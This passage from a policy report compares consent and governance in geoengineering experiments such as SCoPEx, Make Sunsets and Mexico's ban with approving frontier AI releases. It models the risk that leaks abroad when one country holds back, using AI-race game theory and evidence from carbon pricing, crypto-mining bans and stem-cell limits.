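The flight also needed approval from the Swedish Space Corporation, the state-owned company that runs the launch site. On 7 March the company announced that it would make the final decision itself and would fly only if the test was legal and "ethically appropriate", according to its *Comment on a planned technical balloon test flight for the Harvard University* (2021). On 31 March it called off the summer flight in agreement with Harvard. The advisory committee had also recommended postponement so that the public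 in Sweden could have its say before any SCoPEx research took place there, according to The Jakarta Post's *Controversial test flight aimed at cooling the planet cancelled* (2021).

That consultation never took place. Shaw and Stock report in *An Update on SCoPEx* that the researchers told the committee in August 2023 that they had suspended work, and that Harvard announced the project's end in March 2024. In Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down*, Keutsch said it was time to pursue other research. The Saami Council's objection clearly helped stop the Kiruna flight, but it is harder to say how much it contributed to the project's end three years later.

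### Who was outside whose decision

The Saami weren't all in the same position, because some were citizens of the country that could refuse the flight:

| Group | Harvard's advisory committee | Swedish Space Corporation |
|---|---|---|
| Americans | Held almost all the seats | Outsiders |
| Saami in Sweden | Outsiders | Citizens of the state that owned it |
| Other Swedes | Outsiders | Citizens of the state that owned it |
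| Saami in Norway, Finland and Russia | Outsiders | Outsiders |
| People in the rest of the world | Outsiders | Outsiders |

Talati (2024), who co-chaired the committee, recalls in *Brief Reflections on the SCoPEx Advisory Committee and Implications for Research Governance* that Harvard created it for an experiment inside the United States. Its membership partly reflected that, though by the end it included researchers from Barbados and Japan. Talati also thinks Harvard created the committee too late.

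The objectors had influence mainly because the team needed a Swedish launch site. Smith (2025), in a presentation supporting field experiments, notes that operating bases will require the host country's consent. An American AI company doesn't need a site in Nigeria to release a model. Nigeria could try to block the service, but that wouldn't protect Nigerians from a pandemic that someone elsewhere started with the model's help.

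The Saami Council also invoked Indigenous peoples' right to free, prior and informed consent, which most outsiders lack. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples calls for this consent to certain projects that affect them. In *Sámi Council resistance to a solar radiation management experiment*, Cooper asks what the right could mean for a matter of global concern. Some governments treat it as a duty to consult, which they may satisfy by sharing information and then going ahead. A stronger interpretation would give the people concerned a share in the decision.

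Even the stronger version depends on who speaks for a community. *Dimming the midnight sun?* describes a company's experiment adding iron to the ocean off Haida Gwaii, in western Canada. One of the islands' two Haida band councils had approved it, but many Haida rejected the project and said the council did not express the community's majority opinion. In Australia, by contrast, researchers testing a way to brighten clouds over the Great Barrier Reef obtained the consent of the local Indigenous organisation, which sent an observer.

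Consent of this kind suits a test whose effects stay local. If the Saami had agreed to the Kiruna flight, they would have permitted the use of their own lands and skies, but they could not have consented for farmers in India whose rains might change if somebody later sprayed the stratosphere.

### The committee's lessons and the case for testing

The advisory committee developed a framework of five reviews, covering safety, finances, law, scientific merit and public engagement. It spent much of its time on engagement, and advised future teams to start talking to communities as early as possible, include social scientists, avoid assuming what people will worry about, and plan how to respond to their concerns.

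According to UC Santa Cruz, SCoPEx advisory committee co-chair Sikina Jinnah and some other members thought the engagement work needed further development before they could recommend going ahead. Louise Bedsworth, an earlier chair, writes in Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee* that the committee started years after the project, so outsiders saw it as an afterthought or a way to justify a decision already made. A citizen panel on AI could have the same problem if it first heard about a system after the company had spent billions of dollars on it and was ready to sell it.

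SilverLining's *Comment on proposed governance framework for Harvard University's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment* argued that public engagement should not directly affect decisions about a small experiment. SilverLining, an American non-profit that supports research on climate interventions, thought that questions about geoengineering in general belonged in a wider political process. This approach is reasonable within one country but works less well for a global technology, because no world political process exists to take up the questions that the smaller review leaves out.

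Supporters of testing argue that refusing to test also puts people at risk. Jinnah points out that those who have contributed least to climate change are suffering most from it, and thinks this creates a moral responsibility to consider the technology. Smith adds that vulnerable countries will want to know whether they could rely on it, and that even sceptical governments need to understand it well enough to detect its use by others. If spraying could prevent deadly heatwaves, refusing to test it would mean that people died because nobody had learned how to do it safely. Tests could also show that spraying doesn't work as hoped, which would be a reason to abandon it.

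Gernot Wagner, a climate economist, argues in Temple (2024), *Harvard has halted its long-planned atmospheric geoengineering experiment*, that when responsible researchers hold back, they leave room for irresponsible people to act. Researchers may also become less open. Bedsworth quotes one of SCoPEx's lead investigators, who concluded from the Swedish dispute that "if we do this again, we won't be open in the same way". Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* reports that publicly visible tests have met strong resistance while similar work advances in less visible settings.

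These are good reasons to make consultation a standard requirement, so that openness doesn't put a team at a disadvantage. They are weaker reasons to override an objection, since a threat to do the same thing in secret could justify almost anything. An AI company could similarly avoid a strict panel by keeping a powerful system for its own use and never asking for approval to release it.

### Make Sunsets and Mexico

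Luke Iseman, who co-founded the start-up Make Sunsets, said he had launched two weather balloons, each containing a few grams of sulphur dioxide, in Baja California, Mexico, in April 2022. He had asked no government for approval, and the balloons carried no monitoring equipment, so he did not know whether they reached the stratosphere. Temple (2022) reports in *A startup says it's begun releasing particles into the atmosphere* that the company was already selling "cooling credits" for future flights at $10 per gram. Keith, who opposed the venture, said the amounts posed no real environmental danger, since an airliner can emit about 100 grams of sulphur a minute.

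Iseman later changed his account, telling the Wall Street Journal that he had launched a single balloon, and the company referred to its activities in Mexico with the qualifier "if there were any", according to Gizmodo. Mexico had responded to a launch that the company had announced but nobody had independently observed.

On 13 January 2023 Mexico's environment ministry and its science council, Conacyt, announced that they would not permit solar geoengineering experiments in the country. Conacyt's *La experimentación con geoingeniería solar no será permitida en México* (2023) cites the lack of any international agreement for supervising such activities, and studies predicting uneven harm, including torrential rain, tropical drought and damage to the ozone layer. It also cites the precautionary principle and a 2010 UN decision on geoengineering, and objects that the company had acted without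 notice and without the consent of the Mexican government or nearby communities.

A few grams of sulphur dioxide could not cause a drought, so the scientific grounds apply to large-scale use. The complaint about consent applies even to a harmless balloon, because a foreign company used Mexican territory without asking. The Saami Council had also made both kinds of objection. An AI release could face the objection about where the technology leads, but seldom the one about territory, because it can endanger people abroad without any physical activity in their country.

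In April 2023 Mexico's government said that any solar geoengineering experiment would need the free, prior and informed consent of the communities whose land it used. But the same announcement repeated that Mexico would not allow the experiments at all (Conacyt, *México antepone el principio precautorio y la justicia climática*, 2023), so a village that wanted to host one could not have overruled the national government. The government was still preparing regulations at the time, and *No Governance Is Governance*, by Carabajal, Santi and colleagues, describes Mexico in 2025 as having announced that it intended to ban experiments.

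The company moved its launches to the United States. By April 2025 it had launched 147 balloons and sold 128,000 cooling credits, according to Inside Climate News' *As EPA Rolls Back Regulations for Large Industrial Polluters*. At one gram per credit, that is about 128 kilograms of sulphur dioxide, or about what 21 flights from San Francisco to New York emit. The US Environmental Protection Agency demanded information from the company, but federal law at the time required the company only to report its releases.

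Mexico's refusal kept the balloons off its territory, which resolves the complaint about consent. But it would not protect Mexicans from large-scale spraying elsewhere, since particles released over Nevada would spread around the world. Refusing an AI system gives a country similarly limited protection, because the activity can move somewhere with weaker rules.

### Britain's research programme

The largest of these efforts is now Exploring Climate Cooling, a £56.8 million programme run by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds high-risk research. When ARIA announced the programme's projects in May 2025, it said that outdoor tests would go ahead only after researchers had published an environmental assessment and consulted local communities. In one project, researchers planned to thicken sea ice in the Canadian Arctic, where the local communities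 are not part of the British public that funds the research.

These conditions are close to what the SCoPEx committee had recommended. They give people near a test a chance to influence it, but they don't give a say to everyone who would be affected if a government later used the technology.

ARIA's *Who decides?* (November 2026) acknowledged that there is still no agreement on who would decide whether to use climate cooling, who would control it, or on what terms. ARIA had funded research on this problem, in which a team led by Danielle Young at the University of Leeds ran three two-day simulated crises. In all, 35 academics, campaigners, policy experts and practitioners played governments and other parties, each with its own aims and red lines.

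None of the three groups agreed on a framework for governing stratospheric spraying. Rivalry and sovereignty influenced the negotiations more than concern about the climate. Players representing governments protected experiments in their own countries by using the lack of agreement on where research ends and deployment begins. The other players often ignored those representing scientists. Countries that could not produce or check evidence for themselves could not take part on equal terms.

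Role-play by 35 people is weak evidence that real governments would fail, especially since nobody had to live with the result. The finding about evidence is more convincing because it doesn't depend on how well the players acted. A government that cannot test a claim has to trust whoever makes it. Nigeria would therefore gain little from the notification rules described earlier if it had no specialists or access to the AI system. ARIA compares the problem with AI safety and nuclear weapons, where governments also worry about sovereignty and who might act first.

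### The 2010 decision and the UN talks

The closest thing to a worldwide rule is a 2010 decision by the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a UN treaty. It asks governments to prevent geoengineering that may affect biodiversity until there is an adequate scientific basis for it and they have properly considered the risks. It exempts small-scale research in a controlled setting.

Mexico's government calls this a moratorium, as did the Swedish campaigners who opposed SCoPEx. An expert quoted in Mongabay's *Geoengineering gains momentum but governance is lacking, critics say* (2024) thinks the decision leaves an opening for small field experiments, and notes that it isn't legally binding. The United States also never joined the treaty, a gap that matters for both the Harvard and Make Sunsets cases.

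Since 2022 a group of academics has campaigned for a stricter measure, an International Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering. More than 390 academics from 54 countries had signed its open letter by early 2023, according to *Mexico Bans Solar Geoengineering Experiments* (Biermann, 2023). Frank Biermann, a political scientist at Utrecht University and one of the campaign's leaders, wants governments to ban development of the technology, as they have banned biological weapons. The letter argues that nobody could govern the technology fairly under present political conditions, and that it would give rich countries an excuse to keep polluting. Biermann praised Mexico's announcement and hoped other governments would follow.

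African governments have taken a similar position. In 2023 their environment ministers called for a global mechanism to prevent the use of solar geoengineering. The Pacific island state of Vanuatu has also supported non-use. At the UN Environment Assembly in February 2024, Switzerland proposed an expert panel to assess the technology's benefits and risks. Mongabay's *Don't even study it* (2024) reports that the United States, Saudi Arabia, Canada and Japan backed the proposal and that African countries opposed it. African states and Mexico wanted any decision to begin by affirming the 2010 moratorium, according to Sur's *El negocio de tapar el sol con un dedo*, a Spanish-language opinion article. The Swiss proposal failed, as an earlier one had.

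These governments represent many of the people most threatened by a warmer climate, so their opposition is a serious problem for anyone who says that research is meant to help poor countries. They also got their way in a forum where they had seats, unlike the Saami in Norway or Russia, who could only write letters. But by blocking an expert panel, they also lost a possible source of independent evidence, which the simulations suggest would be needed most by countries without their own research.

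The talks also didn't stop the research. In October 2026 more than 250 people from six continents met in Reykjavik for a three-day summit on deliberate intervention in the climate. Heatmap's *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a field whose members are still divided over money, governance and deployment but have become much more willing to appear in public. Governments at the UN had blocked an assessment they distrusted, but had no way to stop privately funded work elsewhere.

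### Is an AI release a test or a deployment?

The Saami Council accepted that even a test releasing particles might have little or no effect on its surroundings. It objected because it saw the test as a step towards making the technology acceptable. Supporters of SCoPEx could therefore be right that the balloon would harm nobody without answering the objection.

Releasing a frontier AI system is more like deploying geoengineering than testing it. In the example used throughout this report, the release itself has a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing a tenth of humanity. People around the world, including some who want to misuse the system, may start using it on the first day. A developer can run something closer to a test by letting a small group of specialists examine the system in a closed environment before release. Even that is less safe than Harvard's empty balloon if the system can escape.

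How easily a developer can reverse a release also matters. A company can switch off public access to a model that runs only on its own computers, as happened with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June 2026. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy them. Those copies can last indefinitely, whereas particles sprayed into the stratosphere fall out within a couple of years.

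A release also resembles a test because it can lead to something more dangerous. It earns money for the next system, pushes competitors to keep up and gets the public used to the risk. Suppose that approving the release in the example also raised by 1 percentage point the probability that some developer would later release a system with a 1-in-100 chance of causing the same catastrophe. The added risk would be:

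0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 10,000

That is as large as the risk from the release itself, so the expected deaths would double from 82,000 to about 164,000. A panel that considered only the system under review would miss half of the risk. But approval might prevent more deaths than it caused if people discovered faults in this system that helped developers make later ones safer.

This kind of argument needs evidence that the step changes what happens next, or it could block any research that someone might misuse. The evidence for geoengineering is mixed, since SCoPEx ended without a flight and others went ahead without it. The link is easier to show for AI, because each company uses the income and experience from one system to build its next. A panel could reasonably ask a developer what it plans to build with the proceeds, and people abroad would have as much reason as Americans to want an answer.

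The law would also have to define what counts as a release. Governments in ARIA's simulations exploited the unclear line between research and deployment, and AI companies would have a similar incentive. A company could give a new system to a million users, call it a research preview and argue that it didn't yet need the panel's approval.

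## Models of risk leakage when one country holds back

If an American panel refused an AI release, the company could go abroad, as Make Sunsets did with its balloons, or a foreign competitor could take its place. Unilateral restraint means that one country limits an activity and others do not. Risk leakage is the part of the avoided risk that reappears elsewhere.

If R is the risk that a country removes by stopping the activity at home, and L is the leakage rate, then:

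net risk reduction = R × (1 − L)

Suppose a share *m* of the halted activity moves abroad, where it is *k* times as risky. Then:

L = *m* × *k*

In the earlier example, R is the 82,000 deaths that the release would be expected to cause worldwide. Two sets of invented values give opposite results:

| Safety abroad | *m* | *k* | L | Effect of refusing on expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As good as at home | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 57,400 fewer |
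| Much worse than at home | 0.4 | 3 | 1.2 | 16,400 more |

In the first case, 70 per cent of the reduction remains. In the second, restraint raises the world's risk even though less than half of the activity moves. Restraint has this effect whenever *k* is greater than 1 ÷ *m*, which is 2.5 if *m* is 0.4.

The formula leaves out the systems that foreign developers would have released anyway. A small change in how careful those developers are can matter as much as the activity that moves abroad. Suppose those systems account for 200,000 expected deaths. If an American refusal made them 10 per cent more dangerous, it would add 20,000 deaths, and L in the first case would rise from 0.3 to about 0.54. If it made them 10 per cent safer, L would fall to about 0.06.

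### How risk moves abroad

The simplest channel is relocation. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that if one country taxes data centres, mobile firms may train and run their models in another, and that coordination between countries would reduce this leakage. A company that the panel refused could likewise release its system from abroad. Congress could discourage this by applying the rule to anyone who sells to Americans, but the company could still sell to everyone else. A company that moves keeps its staff and methods, so *k* would stay near 1 unless the company also dropped safety checks that American law had required.

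Foreign rivals could also win the customers and researchers that the refused company loses, and spend the income on their next system. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, disputes the general fear that regulation drives AI development away, arguing that clear rules reduce uncertainty and that investment flows towards regulated markets. That is plausible for rules that set out how a company can get a product approved, but less so for a refusal, which leaves investors with no product to sell.

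Abiri also notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months, and concludes that giving up safety gains only a brief lead. But a rival that is only a few months behind can soon offer customers a replacement for the refused system, which makes *m* larger.

The third channel is a rival that speeds up because it now has a chance of winning. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models races between states, finds that a weak or only moderately hostile laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A pause that let it catch up could therefore cause the use that the pause was meant to prevent. This channel is the most likely to push *k* above 1, since a country that sees a brief opening has a reason to skip tests.

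### Why rivals might slow down too

Some developers progress by studying the leader's products and published research, so they have less to copy if the leader releases nothing. Suppose this reduces the risk from foreign systems by a fifth of R. Then L is −0.2, and the refusal prevents 98,400 expected deaths instead of 82,000. A refusal that only delays the followers does less good, unless somebody uses the extra time to make their systems safer.

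Restraint may also make rivals less afraid of losing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that when one country races to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, its opponents become more likely to race too. Holding back could likewise make them less likely to race, but only if they believe the restraint is real. Beijing, for example, might suspect that an American company was still improving the refused system in private.

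Finally, other governments may adopt the same rule, either because the panel's evidence persuades them or because they get something in return. *The IAEA Solution* models a bargain in which the leader shares some technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. The pact needs no outside enforcement if each side would lose by breaking it. The United States could offer safety methods or medical AI on such terms, but it would have to be sure these wouldn't help the other side build the dangerous system.

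### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the best-known formal model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, it has a 70 per cent chance of success and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

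A team gets 1 for its own success and 0 for a disaster. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 minus its "enmity", which runs from 0 (it doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (losing is as bad as a disaster). The model then finds the safety levels at which no team would gain by changing its own. With μ set at 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Race | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
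|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Hostility between teams makes the race more dangerous, and extra teams usually do too. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about capabilities does as well. A team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners would help, but when everyone's capability is public, the leader knows exactly how much safety it must give up to stay ahead. At full enmity, the second team would give up all its safety to win, so the leader can stay ahead only if its safety level is no higher than its lead. The chance of disaster is then 40 per cent with a lead of 0.6 and 80 per cent with a lead of 0.2.

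The effect of a panel's refusal therefore depends on whether the United States leaves the race or only loses time. If it left for good and only one other developer had been competing, that developer would have no rival and so no reason to cut corners. If it paused for six months and then resumed with a smaller lead, the race would be more dangerous than before. A panel that rules on one release at a time is more likely to delay the United States than to make it leave.

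The model assumes that somebody builds powerful AI only once and that only the winner can cause a disaster. So far, several companies have released a series of frontier AI systems, any of which could go wrong.

### What rivals know about each other

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model of two states, a higher score only improves the odds of winning. How much it improves them depends on the race's "decisiveness", which is high when a small lead almost guarantees victory and low when luck matters more.

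More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting a few corners greatly improves the odds of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. States that can see each other's capabilities may relax if they are far apart, or cut corners if they are close. Armstrong and colleagues found that the second effect is stronger in highly decisive races. In other races, it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own.

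Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the harm of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders boasted about missiles they didn't have, the US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The case shows that the mechanism is possible, but the paper's cases don't test the model because they were chosen to illustrate it.

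A citizen panel that heard evidence in public would reveal how far American developers had got. That might discourage a rival that was far behind but encourage one that learned it was close.

In another version of the model, the loser's tests can also cause a disaster. Both states then take less care, because their own precautions protect them less. This version is closer to frontier AI, and it suggests that rivals' recklessness could make American developers less careful too.

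### Estimating leakage from a model

None of these papers calculates a leakage rate, but a newer model gives enough detail to calculate one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, or pause to make it safe. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A state that pauses has no chance of causing one and can still win, though it is less likely to.

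If both race, the chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent. If one pauses, its own contribution disappears, but the other becomes more likely to win. Their equations give the following results:

| Who pauses | Rival's chance of winning, before and after | L | Chance of catastrophe after the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two equals, predictable progress | 50% → 82% | 0.64 | 12.3% |
| One of two equals, less predictable progress | 50% → 68% | 0.36 | 10.2% |
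| A clear leader, predictable progress | 12% → 38% | 0.29 | 5.7% |

In the first row, the pause removes 7.5 percentage points of risk at home and adds 4.8 abroad. Leakage is lowest when a clear leader pauses, because most of the danger came from the leader and the laggard is still unlikely to win.

Unilateral restraint lowers the chance of catastrophe in all three cases, but only because the model fixes the rival's risk at 15 per cent. If the rival in the first row responded by accepting a 20 per cent risk, the chance of catastrophe would be about 16.4 per cent, higher than if both had raced. A panel would therefore need to know how far behind a rival is and how it treats safety when it thinks it can win.

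### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

If one country refuses to race, whether its rivals also hold back depends on what they want. If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, like the game in the 42-nation cooperation study, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) shows that the same race can be either game. Two countries choose between normal and accelerated development. Suppose the first to build AGI gains 100 points and the second gains 20. If both choose the same speed, each has a 50 per cent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, its chance rises to 75 per cent, which raises its expected gain by 20 points (a quarter of the 80-point difference).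 If either accelerates, both also lose points for the expected harm from a catastrophe.

With a cost of 10 points, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. The American payoff comes first in each cell:

| | China holds back | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 60, 60 | 30, 70 |
| **US accelerates** | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |

With a cost of 30 points, it is a stag hunt:

| | China holds back | China accelerates |
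|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 60, 60 | 10, 50 |
| **US accelerates** | 50, 10 | 30, 30 |

The switch comes when catastrophe costs 20 points, which equals the gain from accelerating alone. Even in the second table, the United States does better by accelerating if it expects China to accelerate too (30 points instead of 10). A refusal by an American panel would benefit the country only if China also held back.

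In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, argue that the AI race is a stag hunt, an image they take from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but each could leave to catch a hare alone. The stag is frontier AI that advances slowly enough to be made safe, and the hare is a temporary lead. All the hunters prefer the stag, so a hunter leaves for a hare only when he no longer trusts the others to stay.

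On this view, rivals need assurance more than coercion. Landemore and Tang say assurance requires verification and a witness that all sides trust, and they would have a global citizens' assembly serve as that witness. Evaluators who are engaged by the companies and judge them against the companies' own thresholds can't reassure a rival government.

The stag hunt reading can hold even if catastrophe is unlikely. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares building superintelligence with nobody building it. If a catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, the race becomes a stag hunt once the chance of catastrophe passes 10 per cent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 per cent. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the belief that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage makes winning attractive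 but also makes a race more likely to lead to war.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, a catastrophe would hit the winner and the loser alike, so the harm cancels out of each country's decision and both race no matter how large the harm is. This is convincing if the rival will deploy anyway, because holding back then doesn't spare a country the catastrophe, but it fails if holding back could lead to nobody deploying, the outcome that makes cooperation worth attempting in a stag hunt.

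The RAND and LessWrong models also rest on the assumption that one country racing creates as much risk as two, so if China races, American restraint removes no risk (L = 1). Roussel and colleagues' model, in which a lone pause removes some risk, is a better guide to what a panel could achieve alone.

### What would show which game it is

The useful evidence is about what each side would do if it were sure the other had stopped. The current race among companies and countries doesn't settle the question, because mutual racing is stable in both games.

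Whether rivals race or pause depends heavily on how bad their leaders think a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues model two equal rivals with predictable progress, each with everything to lose if the other wins. If a catastrophe would be between about 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad as winning safely would be good, the rivals are in a stag hunt, where each does best to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Below that range both race, and above it both pause whatever the other does.

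Leaders show signs of taking the danger seriously. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for pacing frontier AI development. Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two presidents' next meeting. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. But talking about a danger requires little sacrifice, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. It would be better evidence if a government gave up something valuable, for example by letting foreign inspectors into its data centres.

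Another fact to establish is how quickly each side would notice cheating. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Lasting restraint can't hold when the risk of outrunning safety is low, and an all-out race can't hold when it is high. At intermediate risk, either can persist. In one example with intermediate risk, a leader that slows down against a rival that never does earns about 1.5 per cent less than if it had kept racing. If the rival responds by slowing down too, both firms do better than in a race.

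Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. If a firm can hide its progress until it deploys a system, it can build a lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who track internal work could reveal this progress sooner. An American panel could therefore learn something by testing whether Chinese developers would accept the same inspections as American ones.

### Whether a panel answers for what rivals do

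Landemore and Tang write that "If we slow down, China wins" is the main argument American companies and officials use against binding rules, and they call the global race the "best excuse" for the domestic one. Suppose panels in Washington and Beijing each approve a dangerous release because each expects the other to. Both predictions come true, people in Nigeria face both risks, and each country can say that its own refusal would have changed nothing.

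The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar problem, in which George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, is offered a job developing them. If he turns it down, a more zealous colleague will take it and work faster. Williams objected to the view that George is as responsible for what the colleague would do as for what he does himself. A foreign developer that releases a system after an American refusal has likewise made its own choice and deserves most of the blame for the result. Nigerians have a claim against being endangered by Americans, and a refusal respects that claim even if someone else then violates a similar one.

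The panel should still take foreseeable reactions into account. If there were good evidence that L was 1.2, a refusal would lead to 16,400 more expected deaths, and people abroad would have reason to prefer the American release. Their preference would not amount to consent, but it would be a strong reason for the panel to reconsider.

The evidence would have to be good, because a developer that wants approval benefits from exaggerating how much activity would move and how reckless its rivals are. Doubt about L doesn't automatically favour approval. If the panel thought values of 0.3 and 1.2 were equally likely, the average would be 0.75, and a refusal would still prevent 20,500 expected deaths.

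The United States would share more of the blame if it helped the risk move abroad. It might refuse a release at home but let the company license the same model to a foreign firm, or sell a rival the chips needed to replace it. Officials would probably make those decisions, so the government could be at fault even if the panel was not. A panel that foresaw the problem could make its refusal cover foreign licences too.

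## Evidence from restraint by one country in AI and other fields

No known study has measured the leakage rate, L, for frontier AI. Economists have estimated it for carbon emissions and cryptocurrency mining. Two American restrictions on biological research also give some idea of how scientists respond to limits set by their own government.

### Carbon prices and border charges

Carbon leakage is climate economists' term for a rise in emissions abroad caused by cuts at home. The European Union's emissions trading system caps emissions from power stations and factories and makes their owners hold a permit for each tonne. A steelmaker facing that cost may lose orders to a competitor in a country that doesn't charge for emissions, or build its next plant there. Emissions abroad can also rise because Europe burns less coal and gas, which makes both cheaper elsewhere. Leakage can be negative,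 meaning emissions abroad fall, if other countries adopt cleaner technology that the regulated firms developed.

*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviewed 64 studies. In the 25 that forecast leakage rates with economic models, the estimates ranged from −8 to 90 per cent and averaged 27. At the average rate, the refusal in the earlier example would still prevent about 60,000 of the 82,000 expected deaths. Forecasts were lower when the rules covered more of the world's emissions. In one model, leakage through trade fell from 28 to 3 per cent when China was assumed to join the EU's effort.

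A border charge makes importers pay for the carbon emitted in producing their goods, so foreign producers gain less from lax rules in their own countries. Chen and colleagues found that including one lowered the leakage forecasts by about 8 percentage points, which leaves most of the leakage in place. By contrast, *Climate Protection Scenarios until 2050 Considering CO2 Price Differences and Carbon Leakage* (2025) uses two quite different economic models to argue that an effective European charge could do a lot to counter leakage. Data on the charge's actual effects will take time. According to Frontier Economics (2026), the EU is phasing it in between 2026 and 2034 while phasing out free permits for the same industries.

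Studies of carbon prices after their introduction have found less leakage than the models predicted, at least in trade. Chen and colleagues pooled three of these studies and found an effect on international trade too small to distinguish from zero. But French and German firms, and Chinese firms under regional pilot schemes, did move investment, setting up more subsidiaries in places without a carbon price. Some regulated Chinese firms also shifted emissions to sister companies that the rules didn't cover. In Tokyo and neighbouring Saitama, by contrast, firms cut emissions even at sites outside the schemes.

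The low figures for trade may reflect the design of the policies more than the behaviour of firms. Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, points out in its *Factsheet Klimaallianzen* (2026) that carbon prices have mostly been low and that governments protected the industries most likely to leave. An analysis on VoxEU does find that heavily polluting activity grew outside the EU as regulated industries inside it cut their emissions. A panel's refusal would be much harsher than a modest carbon price, because the company could not pay a fee and carry on.

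### China's ban on cryptocurrency mining

China's ban on cryptocurrency mining is a closer comparison because it restricted a computing industry. Miners use large numbers of specialised machines to compete at solving puzzles, and the winner earns new coins. More than half of the world's Bitcoin mining took place in China until the government suddenly banned it in May 2021.

In *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries*, George, Han and Salvo (2026) compared Chinese provinces that had hosted cryptocurrency miners before the ban with provinces that had not. Electricity use in the four main mining provinces fell by 4,679 gigawatt-hours a month, about as much as Portugal uses. Chinese exports of mining machines to the United States then rose, as did electricity use in American states that already had established miners. Old coal plants supplied much of the extra power. George and colleagues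 estimate that this relocation undid 31 to 37 per cent of the ban's effect. The true share may be higher, because they counted only China and the United States, and miners also moved to Kazakhstan.

Activity can also become dirtier when it moves, and *k* in the leakage formula measures this change. *Revisiting Bitcoin's carbon footprint* (De Vries, Gallersdörfer and colleagues, 2022) estimates that Bitcoin mining emitted 17 per cent more carbon per unit of electricity in August 2021 than it did on average in 2020. Miners had lost access to Chinese hydropower, and some had moved to Kazakhstan, where they used electricity from inefficient coal plants.

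Theory predicts that leakage from a mining ban should approach or exceed 100 per cent. Bitcoin pays out the same number of coins however many miners compete for them, so when one country's miners stop, the rest earn more and newcomers join until the lost activity returns. Ibañez, Ladda and colleagues, who mostly work at blockchain research organisations, conclude in *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) that a ban in a country with clean electricity can therefore raise global emissions. They also cite an earlier forecast that the Chinese ban would either cut emissions by 0.2 per cent or raise them by 4.4 per cent, depending on where the miners went. George and colleagues measured far less leakage than theory predicts. The countries missing from their data may explain part of the difference, and some miners in China resumed work despite the ban.

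### American limits on stem-cell research

In August 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Scientists could use federal money only for cell lines that already existed, because making new ones destroyed embryos. The government at first counted more than 60 eligible lines, but only about 20 proved usable. The restriction was much milder than a ban, because private and state-funded work remained legal and the same decision allowed the first federal grants in the field.

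In 2012, the economists Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern compared American research in the field with research in other fields and countries, and estimated that US output had run 35 to 40 per cent below the expected level. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003. The later recovery was due mainly to researchers at elite universities and to Americans who worked with partners abroad.

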